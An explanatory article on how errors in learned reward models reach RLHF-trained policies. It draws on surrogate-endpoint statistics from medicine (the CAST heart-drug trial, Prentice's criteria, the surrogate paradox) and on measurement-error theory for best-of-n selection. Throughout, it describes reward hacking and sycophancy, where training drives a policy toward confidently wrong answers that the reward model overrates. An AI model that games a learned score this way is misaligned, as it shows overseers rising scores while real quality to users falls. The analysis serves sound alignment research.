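# How reward model errors reach the trained policy, and when a learned reward can stand in for human judgement

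## How a learned score comes to replace human judgement in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a piece of text a numerical score predicting how people would rate it. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce higher-scoring answers. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a limited sample of answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains on the predictions. If some of the predictions are wrong, the language model can learn the mistakes.

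### From comparisons to a score

Given a prompt x (the text a user sends), a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y (the text it returns). Researchers call the model in training the policy and write this probability as π(y|x). Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, which has usually learned to answer questions by imitating written demonstrations.

The human data consists mostly of preference pairs, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In response to a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second.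 People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and the answer they prefer need not be correct.

Human preference judgements are expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) puts the price of one at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy produces, and the policy produces new responses at every update. A run of 1,000 updates with 1,000 responses each would need a million scores, which would cost a million dollars at a dollar apiece. The judges would also have to score each batch before the next update could begin.

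Researchers used automatic scores in place of human judgement before RLHF. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how they trained translation and summarisation systems on formulas that count the words an output shares with a human-written text. The systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well. RLHF replaced the fixed formula with a score learned from human judgements.

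To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)) over the pairs. Here r̂ is the learned reward, as distinct from the true reward, r, which is the value that the intended human judges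 would give the response.

The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so the comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore does not show that the first answer is better. Some training recipes compare scores across prompts anyway. Lambert describes one that pools the responses to many prompts and keeps the top scorers overall, so its ranking depends partly on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

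### The training objective, and an error in the exponent

With a reward model in hand, developers look for the policy that maximises

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average learned reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the policy favours responses that the reference would rarely give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains the penalty as a way to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still include the penalty.

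In practice an algorithm samples responses, scores them, subtracts the penalty, makes the better-scoring responses slightly more probable, and repeats. The policy that this process approaches has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) describes the solution as a reweighting of what the reference policy already supports: a response with zero probability at the start keeps zero probability. That offers less protection than it seems to, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of text.

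The reward error, e, is the learned reward r̂ minus the true reward r, so r̂ = r + e. A positive error means the reward model overrates the response. Substituting r + e for the reward in the formula adds e/β to the exponent.

An invented case with two responses shows the effect. Response A is correct and plain. Response B is confident and wrong. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, so judges would prefer A in 73% of comparisons. The reward model scores A correctly but gives B 1.5, an error of +1.5, and so predicts that judges would prefer B 62% of the time. The odds of B against A in the trained policy are

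(0.2/0.8) · exp((0 − 1)/β) · exp(1.5/β).

The middle factor is the effect of the true rewards, and the last is the effect of the error. The error multiplies the odds of B by about 400 at β = 0.25 and by more than three million at β = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability of B | Mean learned reward | Mean reward error | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Trained, β = 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
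| Trained, β = 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

The learned reward rises down the table while the true reward falls almost to zero. Training on the true reward at β = 0.25 would have cut the probability of B to about 0.5%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the same point more generally. When the reward is weighted heavily relative to the penalty, a small gap between two scores shifts a lot of probability, so a flaw that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

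The damage from an error depends on how the error varies among responses to the same prompt. In this case, the error did harm because it was large enough to reverse the order of A and B. If the reward model had given B 0.5, still an overestimate, A would have kept the higher score, and at β = 0.1 the policy would give B less than 0.2% of the time. An error that shifted both scores by the same amount would not change the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards lead to the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

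### Where the error is measured and where it acts

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, such as held-out preference pairs. This set is the audit distribution. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses the policy produces during training, and it changes as training continues.

Suppose that the auditors in the example draw their responses from the reference policy. They meet B one time in five and find a mean error of 0.30. After training at β = 0.1 the mean error is 1.46. Nobody has touched the reward model in between, and it still gives both responses exactly the scores it gave before. The policy has simply moved to the response on which those scores are worst. For any policy,

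change in true reward = change in learned reward − change in mean reward error,

where each change runs from the reference policy to the trained one. Here the learned reward rises by 0.39, the mean error rises by 1.16, and the true reward drops by 0.77. A developer who watches only r̂ sees the first of these numbers.

The audit can also miss an overrated response because it is rare. Suppose the reference policy gives B once in a thousand responses. An audit of 500 responses would have about a 61% chance of containing no B, and the mean error under the reference policy would be 0.0015. Training at β = 0.1 would still raise the share of B to 13%. Real prompts have an enormous number of possible responses, and training searches among them for high scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot by itself guarantee a good policy, because the policy may favour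 outputs that were rare or missing in the preference data.

One remedy is to gather fresh judgements on responses from the current model or its close relatives. Lambert reports that teams commonly assume such data is best, and points to early versions of Claude and Llama 2 as models that went through several training rounds. This checks the reward model on responses closer to those the policy produces, but it requires more of the human labelling that the reward model was meant to reduce.

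### Two other ways to use the comparisons

Best-of-n selection leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores each one with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. The optimization pressure is set by n instead of β. Drawing more responses makes it more likely that one will be very good, or that the reward model will badly overrate one. A related method, rejection sampling, then trains the model on the highest-scoring responses. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt as the usual range.

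Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward as β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. The preference pairs can then train the policy directly, without sampling responses during training. The log-ratio between the trained policy and the reference still acts as a learned reward, so a mistaken pattern in the preference data can reach the policy this way too.

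### Where learned scores now enter training

Some tasks need no learned score because a program can check the response, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Much recent training uses these verifiable rewards, but they cover a narrow part of what people want from a response. Liu and colleagues note that they do not directly measure helpfulness, safety or tone. Developers still need human judgement of those qualities, or a substitute for it. The preference reward model is the oldest of the substitutes described here.

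Developers can also use AI judges in place of human raters, asking a capable language model which of two responses is better or asking it for a score. In Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, the judge applies written principles, and its choices become the training data for a reward model. Lambert estimates that an AI label costs less than one cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI preference data. This difference matters in training because collecting more labels averages out noise but does not remove a bias that the labels share.

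Rubric graders split the judgement of a response into separate criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum, Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where s is the response's score on criterion c_k and w_k is that criterion's weight. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt in which a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and also has a criterion for engaging language. The number of artefacts is easy to check, but whether the language is engaging is as much a matter of opinion as it was without the rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric rewards as strongly dependent on the quality of the grader.

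*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a training process without conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the company uses rubric-guided data and has the policy itself act as the judge. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its answers. The report describes the resulting scores as highly robust. But because the grader changes during training, an audit done at the start may no longer describe the grader in use at the end.

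Safety training often adds a separate score. A cost model estimates how harmful a response is, and the objective either subtracts that cost or keeps it below a limit. Shan and Shao describe rule-based rewards, a related method in which the safety score comes from written rules. A second learned reward or cost, added to an objective that already has a main source of preference, is called an auxiliary reward model. Mixed rewards are becoming common. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric-based, global and code-based scores in a single reward. When scores are summed, the error in a component with weight w also has weight w, and it enters the exponent with the rest of the sum.

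### What the score stands in for

Human judgement is an imperfect measure of what people want, and a reward model that matched it perfectly would reproduce its faults. Judges differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model which ignores those differences can be poorly aligned with the people it should serve. Lambert adds that the layout of the choices affects the answer, that preferences shift as a judge works through many examples, and that paid labellers in a controlled setting may not want what later users want.

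Whose judgement to collect, and how, is a separate problem. Once that is settled, the problem is how well the learned reward r̂ stands in for the judgement it approximates, which comes down to two questions. How does an error in the learned reward reach the policy through training, and when does it grow in the process? And what test, made before or during training, would justify using the score in place of the judges? The statistical theory of measurement error bears on the first question. Medicine has long faced the second with surrogate endpoints, the measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival in drug trials.

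## The CAST heart drug trial and the tests for a surrogate endpoint

Doctors use surrogate endpoints when the outcome they care about takes years to appear or is too rare to measure in a trial of ordinary size. Researchers testing a cancer drug, for example, may measure tumours instead of waiting to see who survives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested one such surrogate in heart disease. Within two years it had shown that two widely used drugs improved the surrogate but raised the death rate.

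### Why doctors trusted the heartbeat

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats that start in its lower chambers, the ventricles. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the biological case for suppressing these beats, which was that they can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a disordered rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, describes supporting statistical evidence from earlier studies, in which heart attack survivors with more frequent extra beats were more likely to die, regardless of how strongly their hearts pumped.

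The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. US regulators had approved both for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the country were taking them by April 1989. But nobody knew whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested only whether a large trial was feasible.

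CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms. According to the trial's registry entry on Veeva, 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 patients. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only those who responded were randomised. 2 Minute Medicine gives the required response as 80–90% suppression. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had passed this stage and been randomly assigned a drug or a placebo. All of them had already shown the desired change in the surrogate, and the trial tested whether maintaining it lengthened their lives.

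In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the interim data, and the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms. The combined figures in the table come from the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), except the final count, which comes from NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The figures for each drug, which include patients who survived a cardiac arrest, come from the safety review *Encainide* and the flecainide label on DrugCentral.

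| Event | On the drug | On placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause, both drugs, 1989 | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Death from arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, both drugs, 1989 | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Sudden death or cardiac arrest, encainide | 24 of 418 (5.7%) | 7 of 416 (1.7%) |
| Death or cardiac arrest, flecainide | 16 of 315 (5.1%) | 7 of 309 (2.3%) |
| Death from any cause, both drugs, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

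Over an average of ten months, patients on the drugs died at about 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. In the final count, arrhythmia caused 43 deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other cardiac causes killed 17 patients on the drugs, many through shock after a new heart attack, and 5 on placebo. The investigators could not explain the excess. Maloney discusses one possibility, that an antiarrhythmic drug can itself turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm. He also notes that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival, apparently by some means other than suppressing extra beats. The surrogate therefore missed both the harm from the antiarrhythmic drugs and the benefit from beta blockers.

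The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until that arm was also stopped in 1991 because of excess deaths. It is still disputed how far the results apply beyond these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied them to many other heart conditions.

### Prentice's criteria and the proportion explained

CAST found the harm by counting deaths. Statisticians wanted to know when a later trial could safely skip that count. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if a test for "no effect on the surrogate" is also a valid test for "no effect on the outcome". Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, and f for a probability distribution. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, give his working criteria as four conditions:

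- f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y): the treatment affects the outcome.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the surrogate predicts the outcome.
- f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S): once the surrogate is known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome.

The last condition is surrogacy, and it does most of the work. In any trial,

f(Y | Z) = Σ f(Y | S = s, Z) · f(S = s | Z), summed over the values s of the surrogate.

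Under surrogacy, f(Y | S = s) replaces the first factor. The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how often each surrogate value occurs. If surrogacy had held in CAST, and fewer extra beats had always meant fewer deaths, the drugs would have saved lives.

Buyse and Molenberghs tested the criteria on a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The outcome was the loss of three or more lines on a vision chart after a year, and the surrogate was the loss of two or more lines after six months. The drug did harm, with 54% of treated patients losing three or more lines after a year, against 38% on placebo. The surrogate rates were nearly the same, at 54% and 37%. After adjustment for the surrogate, the drug's remaining effect was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, P = 0.34).

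On a loose reading the surrogate passes. But a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was too small to detect a remaining effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin had proposed in 1992 to estimate the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − β_S/β,

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome and β_S is that effect after adjustment for the surrogate. In the eye trial, with effects on the log-odds scale, PE = 1 − 0.36/0.66 = 0.45. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35, which is useless in practice. A value above 1 is possible because adjustment can reverse the sign of the effect, so PE is not really a proportion.

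Buyse and Molenberghs preferred to report two other quantities. One is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. They estimated it at 0.94 (interval 0.20 to 3.15). The other is the association between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment, which they estimated as an odds ratio of 18.5 (interval 8.9 to 38.8). The trial therefore had enough data to show that the surrogate predicted a patient's outcome, but far too little to show how the drug's effect on the surrogate translated into an effect on the outcome. Precision is still a problem for the method. Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, applied versions of Prentice's criteria to an Alzheimer's trial and found that reasonable analytic choices changed the width of the confidence interval by up to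 a factor of 17.

The logic also has a gap when the surrogate has more than two values, because a treatment can then change the surrogate without changing the overall outcome rate. Buyse and Molenberghs construct a trial with 500 patients in each arm and a surrogate with levels 0, 1 and 2. In both arms, the outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at those levels, so surrogacy holds exactly. The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level to the bottom and 100 from the middle to the top. The surrogate's distribution changes a great deal, but 56% of patients have the outcome in each arm because the two shifts offset each other.

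### Comparing the same patient under both treatments

Testing for surrogacy means comparing people who have the same surrogate value after treatment, but who may have differed before it. In a trial like CAST, a patient with few extra heartbeats on placebo has a heart that settled by itself, while a patient with equally few on the drug may have a heart that would not have settled without it. A difference in death rates between the two groups therefore mixes the drug's effect with the effect of differences between their hearts.

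Frangakis and Rubin dealt with this in 2002 by giving each patient two potential surrogate values, S(0) without the treatment and S(1) with it, and two potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1). A principal surrogate satisfies

f(Y(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = f(Y(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s), for every s.

In words, the treatment has no average effect on the outcome among patients whose surrogate it would not change. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, call this property causal necessity. Each patient receives only one treatment, so nobody observes both S(0) and S(1), and researchers have to model the missing value. Roberts, Elliott and Taylor (2022), in *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models*, describe a curve that plots the average of Y(1) − Y(0) against S(1) − S(0). For a good surrogate, this average is zero where the treatment does not change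 the surrogate and nonzero where it does.

### Evidence from many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues took another approach in 2000. They treated each past trial as one data point. If trial i finds an effect α_i on the surrogate and an effect β_i on the outcome, the relation across trials is

β_i = λ0 + λ1 · α_i + error_i.

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the outcome that treatment effects on the surrogate account for. A separate individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts a single patient's outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* follows earlier work by Daniels and Hughes in defining the ideal case as a non-zero slope λ1, a zero intercept λ0 and zero error variance. A non-zero intercept would mean that treatments affect the outcome even when they do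 not change the surrogate.

A high individual-level R² does not guarantee a high trial-level one. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* includes a case in which a treatment affects the surrogate and survival by separate routes, so the size of one effect does not predict the size of the other. Britain's NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to pay for, warns against relying on patient-level association alone. Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting any benefit in the outcome. It is useful because a surrogate may be too imprecise to predict small benefits but still good enough to predict large ones.

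Trial-level validation needs many trials, and a new treatment has to resemble the ones in the regression for the prediction to hold. A regression fitted to drugs that never provoke arrhythmias could not have predicted encainide's effect. The same kind of regression can be run on language models, with one data point per trained policy.

### The surrogate index

Economists often have the two halves of the evidence in different places. They have an experiment that is too recent to show long-term results, and older records that link short-term results to long-term ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them. From the older records they estimate the average outcome for people with surrogate values s and background characteristics x:

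μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x] in the older records.

They then compute μ for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and control averages. In a California job-training experiment, this method recovered the effect on employment over nine years from only six quarters of employment and earnings data, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting to measure the effect directly.

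The method depends on three assumptions.

**Unconfoundedness.** Among people with the same background, treatment in the experiment is independent of the potential surrogates and outcomes. Randomisation secures this.

**Surrogacy.** Y is independent of the treatment given S and X, which is Prentice's condition again.

**Comparability.** Given S and X, Y has the same distribution in the older records as in the experiment. The older records must also contain the surrogate values that occur in the experiment, since μ has to be estimated at those values.

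Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together cannot be tested when no dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome. They suggest using several surrogates at once. In one of their examples, a company uses records from informative advertisements to predict purchases from clicks. A clickbait advertisement then raises clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would remove some of the bias in the prediction, though probably not all of it. The same method suits an AI judge that scores many responses when people have judged only a few.

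### How the surrogate paradox arises

Chen and colleagues named the surrogate paradox in 2007, in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines it as a case in which, on average, the treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing that the first two effects are positive is therefore not enough to conclude that the treatment improves the outcome.

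A paradox like this can arise when the treatment has an effect that bypasses the surrogate, as when a drug suppresses extra beats but separately provokes a lethal rhythm.

Confounding can also make a surrogate misleading. A badly damaged heart may produce more extra beats and also be more likely to fail, so the beats would predict death even if they did not cause it. Suppressing them would then bring no benefit, and any harmful side effect would leave patients worse off.

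In the least obvious case, a drug improves the surrogate on average and a better surrogate improves survival on average, yet the drug may not improve survival, because the people whose surrogate improves are not the people who benefit from the improvement. This can happen in an invented population where the drug affects survival only through heart rhythm.

| Group | Share of patients | Drug's effect on rhythm | Effect of corrected rhythm on survival | Drug's effect on survival |
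|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds strongly | 60% | +0.90 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Responds weakly | 40% | +0.10 | +0.80 | +0.08 |
| Average | | +0.58 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

Although the effects multiply within each group, multiplying their averages across groups does not give the average overall effect, because the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Here the product of the averages is a gain of 0.15, but the covariance is −0.17, so the overall effect is a loss of 0.02.

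The standard tests do not rule any of this out. Chen and colleagues show that the paradox can occur with a surrogate that meets Prentice's surrogacy condition, with a principal surrogate, and even with what Lauritzen called a strong surrogate, where the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The proportion explained describes a treatment that researchers have already tested against the outcome, and it does not show whether the surrogate will work for another treatment. Trial-level regression and the surrogate index can also predict the wrong sign for a new treatment's effect on the outcome if that treatment does not follow the relation between surrogate and outcome in the old data.

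Surrogacy gives some protection when the surrogate has only two values. The effect on the outcome then equals the change in how often the good value occurs, multiplied by the observed difference in outcome between the two values, so harm is impossible if both are positive. The paradox can still occur under surrogacy in Chen's causal sense, if a hidden cause gives the observed difference the opposite sign to the surrogate's real effect.

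Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe a stricter check by Wu and colleagues. At every value of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones, and in at least one arm the outcome must improve steadily as the surrogate rises. The check protects patients only on average. In an example Ma and colleagues construct, surrogacy holds exactly, the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, and a better surrogate value harms nobody. The treatment raises the rate of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but it still harms 23.5% of patients.

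### From drug trials to reward models

The terms carry over to language model training as follows.

| Drug trial | Policy training |
|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt |
| Treatment instead of placebo | Trained policy π instead of reference policy π_ref |
| Surrogate | Learned reward r̂ of the response |
| Outcome | Human judgement of the same response, the true reward r |
| Older records with surrogate and outcome | Human judgements on the audit distribution |
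| New experiment with the surrogate only | Scores on the policy-induced distribution |

Surrogacy now requires that responses to a prompt x with the same learned reward have the same distribution of true reward, whichever policy wrote them:

f(r | r̂, x, π) = f(r | r̂, x, π_ref).

Because the reward error e is r̂ − r, this is the same as requiring the error at a given score to have the same distribution under both policies.

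The comparison with drug trials fits less well on causation. Suppressing extra heartbeats might in principle have lengthened life, but raising a response's score cannot improve the response. The reward model and the human judge assess the same response, so changing the score would not change the judgement. Prentice's conditions still apply as conditions on prediction, but the question of whether the surrogate causes the outcome does not arise. An effect that bypasses the surrogate corresponds to a change in the response that matters to the judge but does not affect the score, such as a false date that the reward model does not detect. Confounding corresponds to a feature, such as length perhaps, that was associated with good answers in the preference data but did not make them good.

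Unlike doctors, developers can give the same prompt to both policies and pay people to judge both responses straight away, so they can test surrogacy. They can also test something close to principal surrogacy. Where the two policies' responses to a prompt receive the same score, judges should on average have no preference between them. This only approximates principal surrogacy, because each policy draws its response at random and another draw could score differently. Wu's check also applies. At each score, judges should rate the trained policy's responses at least as highly as the reference policy's, and their ratings should rise with the score.

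The analogy between CAST and reward models is also strained because training a policy selects for the surrogate at every update, while CAST selected for it only mildly. Doctors in the trial chose among three drugs and kept the patients who responded. Nobody designed encainide by trying thousands of molecules on each patient and keeping whichever suppressed the most abnormal beats.

Surrogacy can still hold under this kind of selection. In the formula for the optimal policy, training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r̂/β)/Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt with the same score get the same factor, so their relative odds do not change. At each score, the trained policy therefore produces the same mix of good and bad responses as the reference did, and surrogacy holds exactly. Best-of-n selection preserves the mix for the same reason. But the trained policy produces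 high scores far more often, which is enough for a surrogate paradox.

In the earlier invented case, response A has a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, and response B has a learned reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. Suppose there is also a response C, with a learned reward of 0 and a true reward of −1, and the reference policy gives A 75% of the time, B 5% and C 20%. Across responses sampled from this policy, the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.86, which would look excellent in an audit. Training at β = 0.1 raises the share of B to 91%. The mean learned reward rises from 0.83 to 1.45, while the mean true reward falls from 0.55 to 0.09.

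A straight line fitted to the reference policy's responses would predict a mean true reward of about 1.6 after training, which is more than any of the three responses is worth. The surrogate index would predict the mean correctly, because it uses the average judgement at each score, and responses scoring 1.5 are judged worse than those scoring 1. But the index needs enough judged examples of B. If the reference policy seldom gives B, the audit may contain none, even though the comparability assumption still holds in theory.

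Actual training can also break surrogacy. The exact result holds for one prompt at a time, but audits usually pool prompts whose scores may not be comparable. Training algorithms also stop short of the optimum, and an update that raises the score on one prompt changes the responses to others. If the objective includes an auxiliary reward model, the result applies to the weighted sum of the two learned rewards. Training then changes the probabilities of two responses with the same main score by different factors if their auxiliary scores differ, so the relation between the main score and human judgement can change during training even though both reward models stay fixed.

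## Picking the best of sixteen answers with a noisy score

Errors-in-variables theory, the branch of statistics that deals with imperfect measurements, separates the real part of a measured gain from the error. Best-of-n selection is the simplest place to apply it to a learned reward, because the language model does not change.

### Sixteen answers and classical error

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a developer returns the one with the highest learned reward. The learned reward r̂ is the sum of the true reward r and an error e. Across possible answers, r and e are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Error that is independent of the true value is called classical error. The variances of independent quantities add, so r̂ has variance 2.

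The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 1.77 ≈ 2.50.

How much of that is true reward? At any given score, r and e add up to the score, and they have identical distributions, so each accounts for half of it on average. When the variances differ, the rule is

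E[r | r̂] = λ · r̂, where λ = Var(r) / (Var(r) + Var(e)).

The proof uses the remainder r − λr̂. Since Cov(r, r̂) = Var(r) = λ · Var(r̂), the remainder has zero covariance with the score. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. λ, the share of the score's variance that comes from the true value, is usually called the reliability ratio, as in *Regression dilution bias*, a guide for medical researchers.

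Here λ = 0.5, so the winner's expected true reward is 0.5 × 2.50 = 1.25. The other 1.25 is error. Errors average zero over all 16 answers, but the winner won partly because its error was high. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would prefer an answer worth 1.25 to an average one 78% of the time, while a reward of 2.50 would imply 92%. Choosing by the true reward would have given an expected true reward of 1.77.

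The same ratio shrinks the slope that a regression finds. Suppose that each extra unit of true reward makes users 4 percentage points more likely to return. A regression of return rates on the learned reward would find only λ × 4 = 2 points per unit, an effect called attenuation. A better model or more data doesn't remove it. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained neural networks on noisy inputs and found that they followed the same formula as a straight-line fit, with a factor of about 0.5 when noise and signal were equally large, and that stronger regularisation made no difference.

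*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) points out that attenuation is harmless for prediction from the noisy measurement but misleading about the effects of interventions. In the example, the weakened slope correctly predicts that winners will raise the return rate by 2 × 2.50 = 5 points, which is also 4 × 1.25. But a developer who used the regression to estimate the benefit of making answers one unit better would get 2 points, when the real benefit is 4.

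### The same choice with Berkson error

Berkson error is independent of the measured value instead of the true one. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* gives the example of assigning every worker in a group the same estimated exposure, though their real exposures vary around it. The true values therefore vary more than the measured ones, whereas with classical error they vary less.

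For a learned reward, Berkson error means that the true reward is r = r̂ − e, where the error e is independent of the score r̂. If the true reward still has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.71 with the score, the score and the error must each have variance 0.5.

| | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the score | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with true reward | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| E[r \| r̂] | 0.5 · r̂ | r̂ |
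| Winner's expected score | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Winner's expected true reward | 1.25 | 1.25 |

A developer can turn the classical score into the Berkson score by halving it. Halving keeps the 16 answers in the same order, so the same answer wins and the true gain is still 1.25, but the winning score now equals the true gain on average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, best-of-n depends on the scores only through their ranks. Rescaling a single score can therefore correct its level, but it can't improve the choice.

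If a reward model perfectly predicted the average judgement given what it can detect in a response, its errors would average zero at every score, as Berkson errors do. For a single prompt, this would remain true after training to the optimum, because surrogacy then holds exactly. It is hard, however, to predict judgements accurately at the rare high scores that training makes common.

### What a KL penalty does with the error

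Training with a KL penalty shifts probability among all possible responses, so the calculation needs a rate of change. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means a weaker penalty. The optimal policy then gives each response its reference probability times exp(t · r̂)/Z_t. The logarithm of this probability changes with t at the rate r̂ − E_t[r̂], where E_t is the average over the current policy's responses. Responses that score above the current average become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Multiplying each response's true reward by its change in probability and adding up gives

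d E_t[r] / dt = E_t[r · (r̂ − E_t[r̂])] = Cov_t(r, r̂).

The mean true reward rises as long as its covariance with the learned reward under the current policy is positive, and falls once that covariance turns negative.

The covariance rule works for any feature of a response if that feature replaces r. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) also derives the total change in a feature g from the reference policy to the trained policy, which is Cov(g, exp(t · r̂))/Z_t under the reference policy. For best-of-n, the change is n · Cov(g, U^(n−1)), where U is the share of reference responses that score no higher than the given response.

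Because r̂ = r + e, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov_t(r, r̂) = Var_t(r) + Cov_t(r, e).

The first part is never negative. True reward can fall only if the responses with the largest positive errors are also bad enough for the second part to outweigh the first. This happens in the earlier example with three responses. The covariance starts at +0.30. As β shrinks, the mean true reward climbs from 0.55 to 0.79 at β ≈ 0.52, where the covariance reaches zero. The mean then falls to 0.09 at β = 0.1, where the covariance is −0.04.

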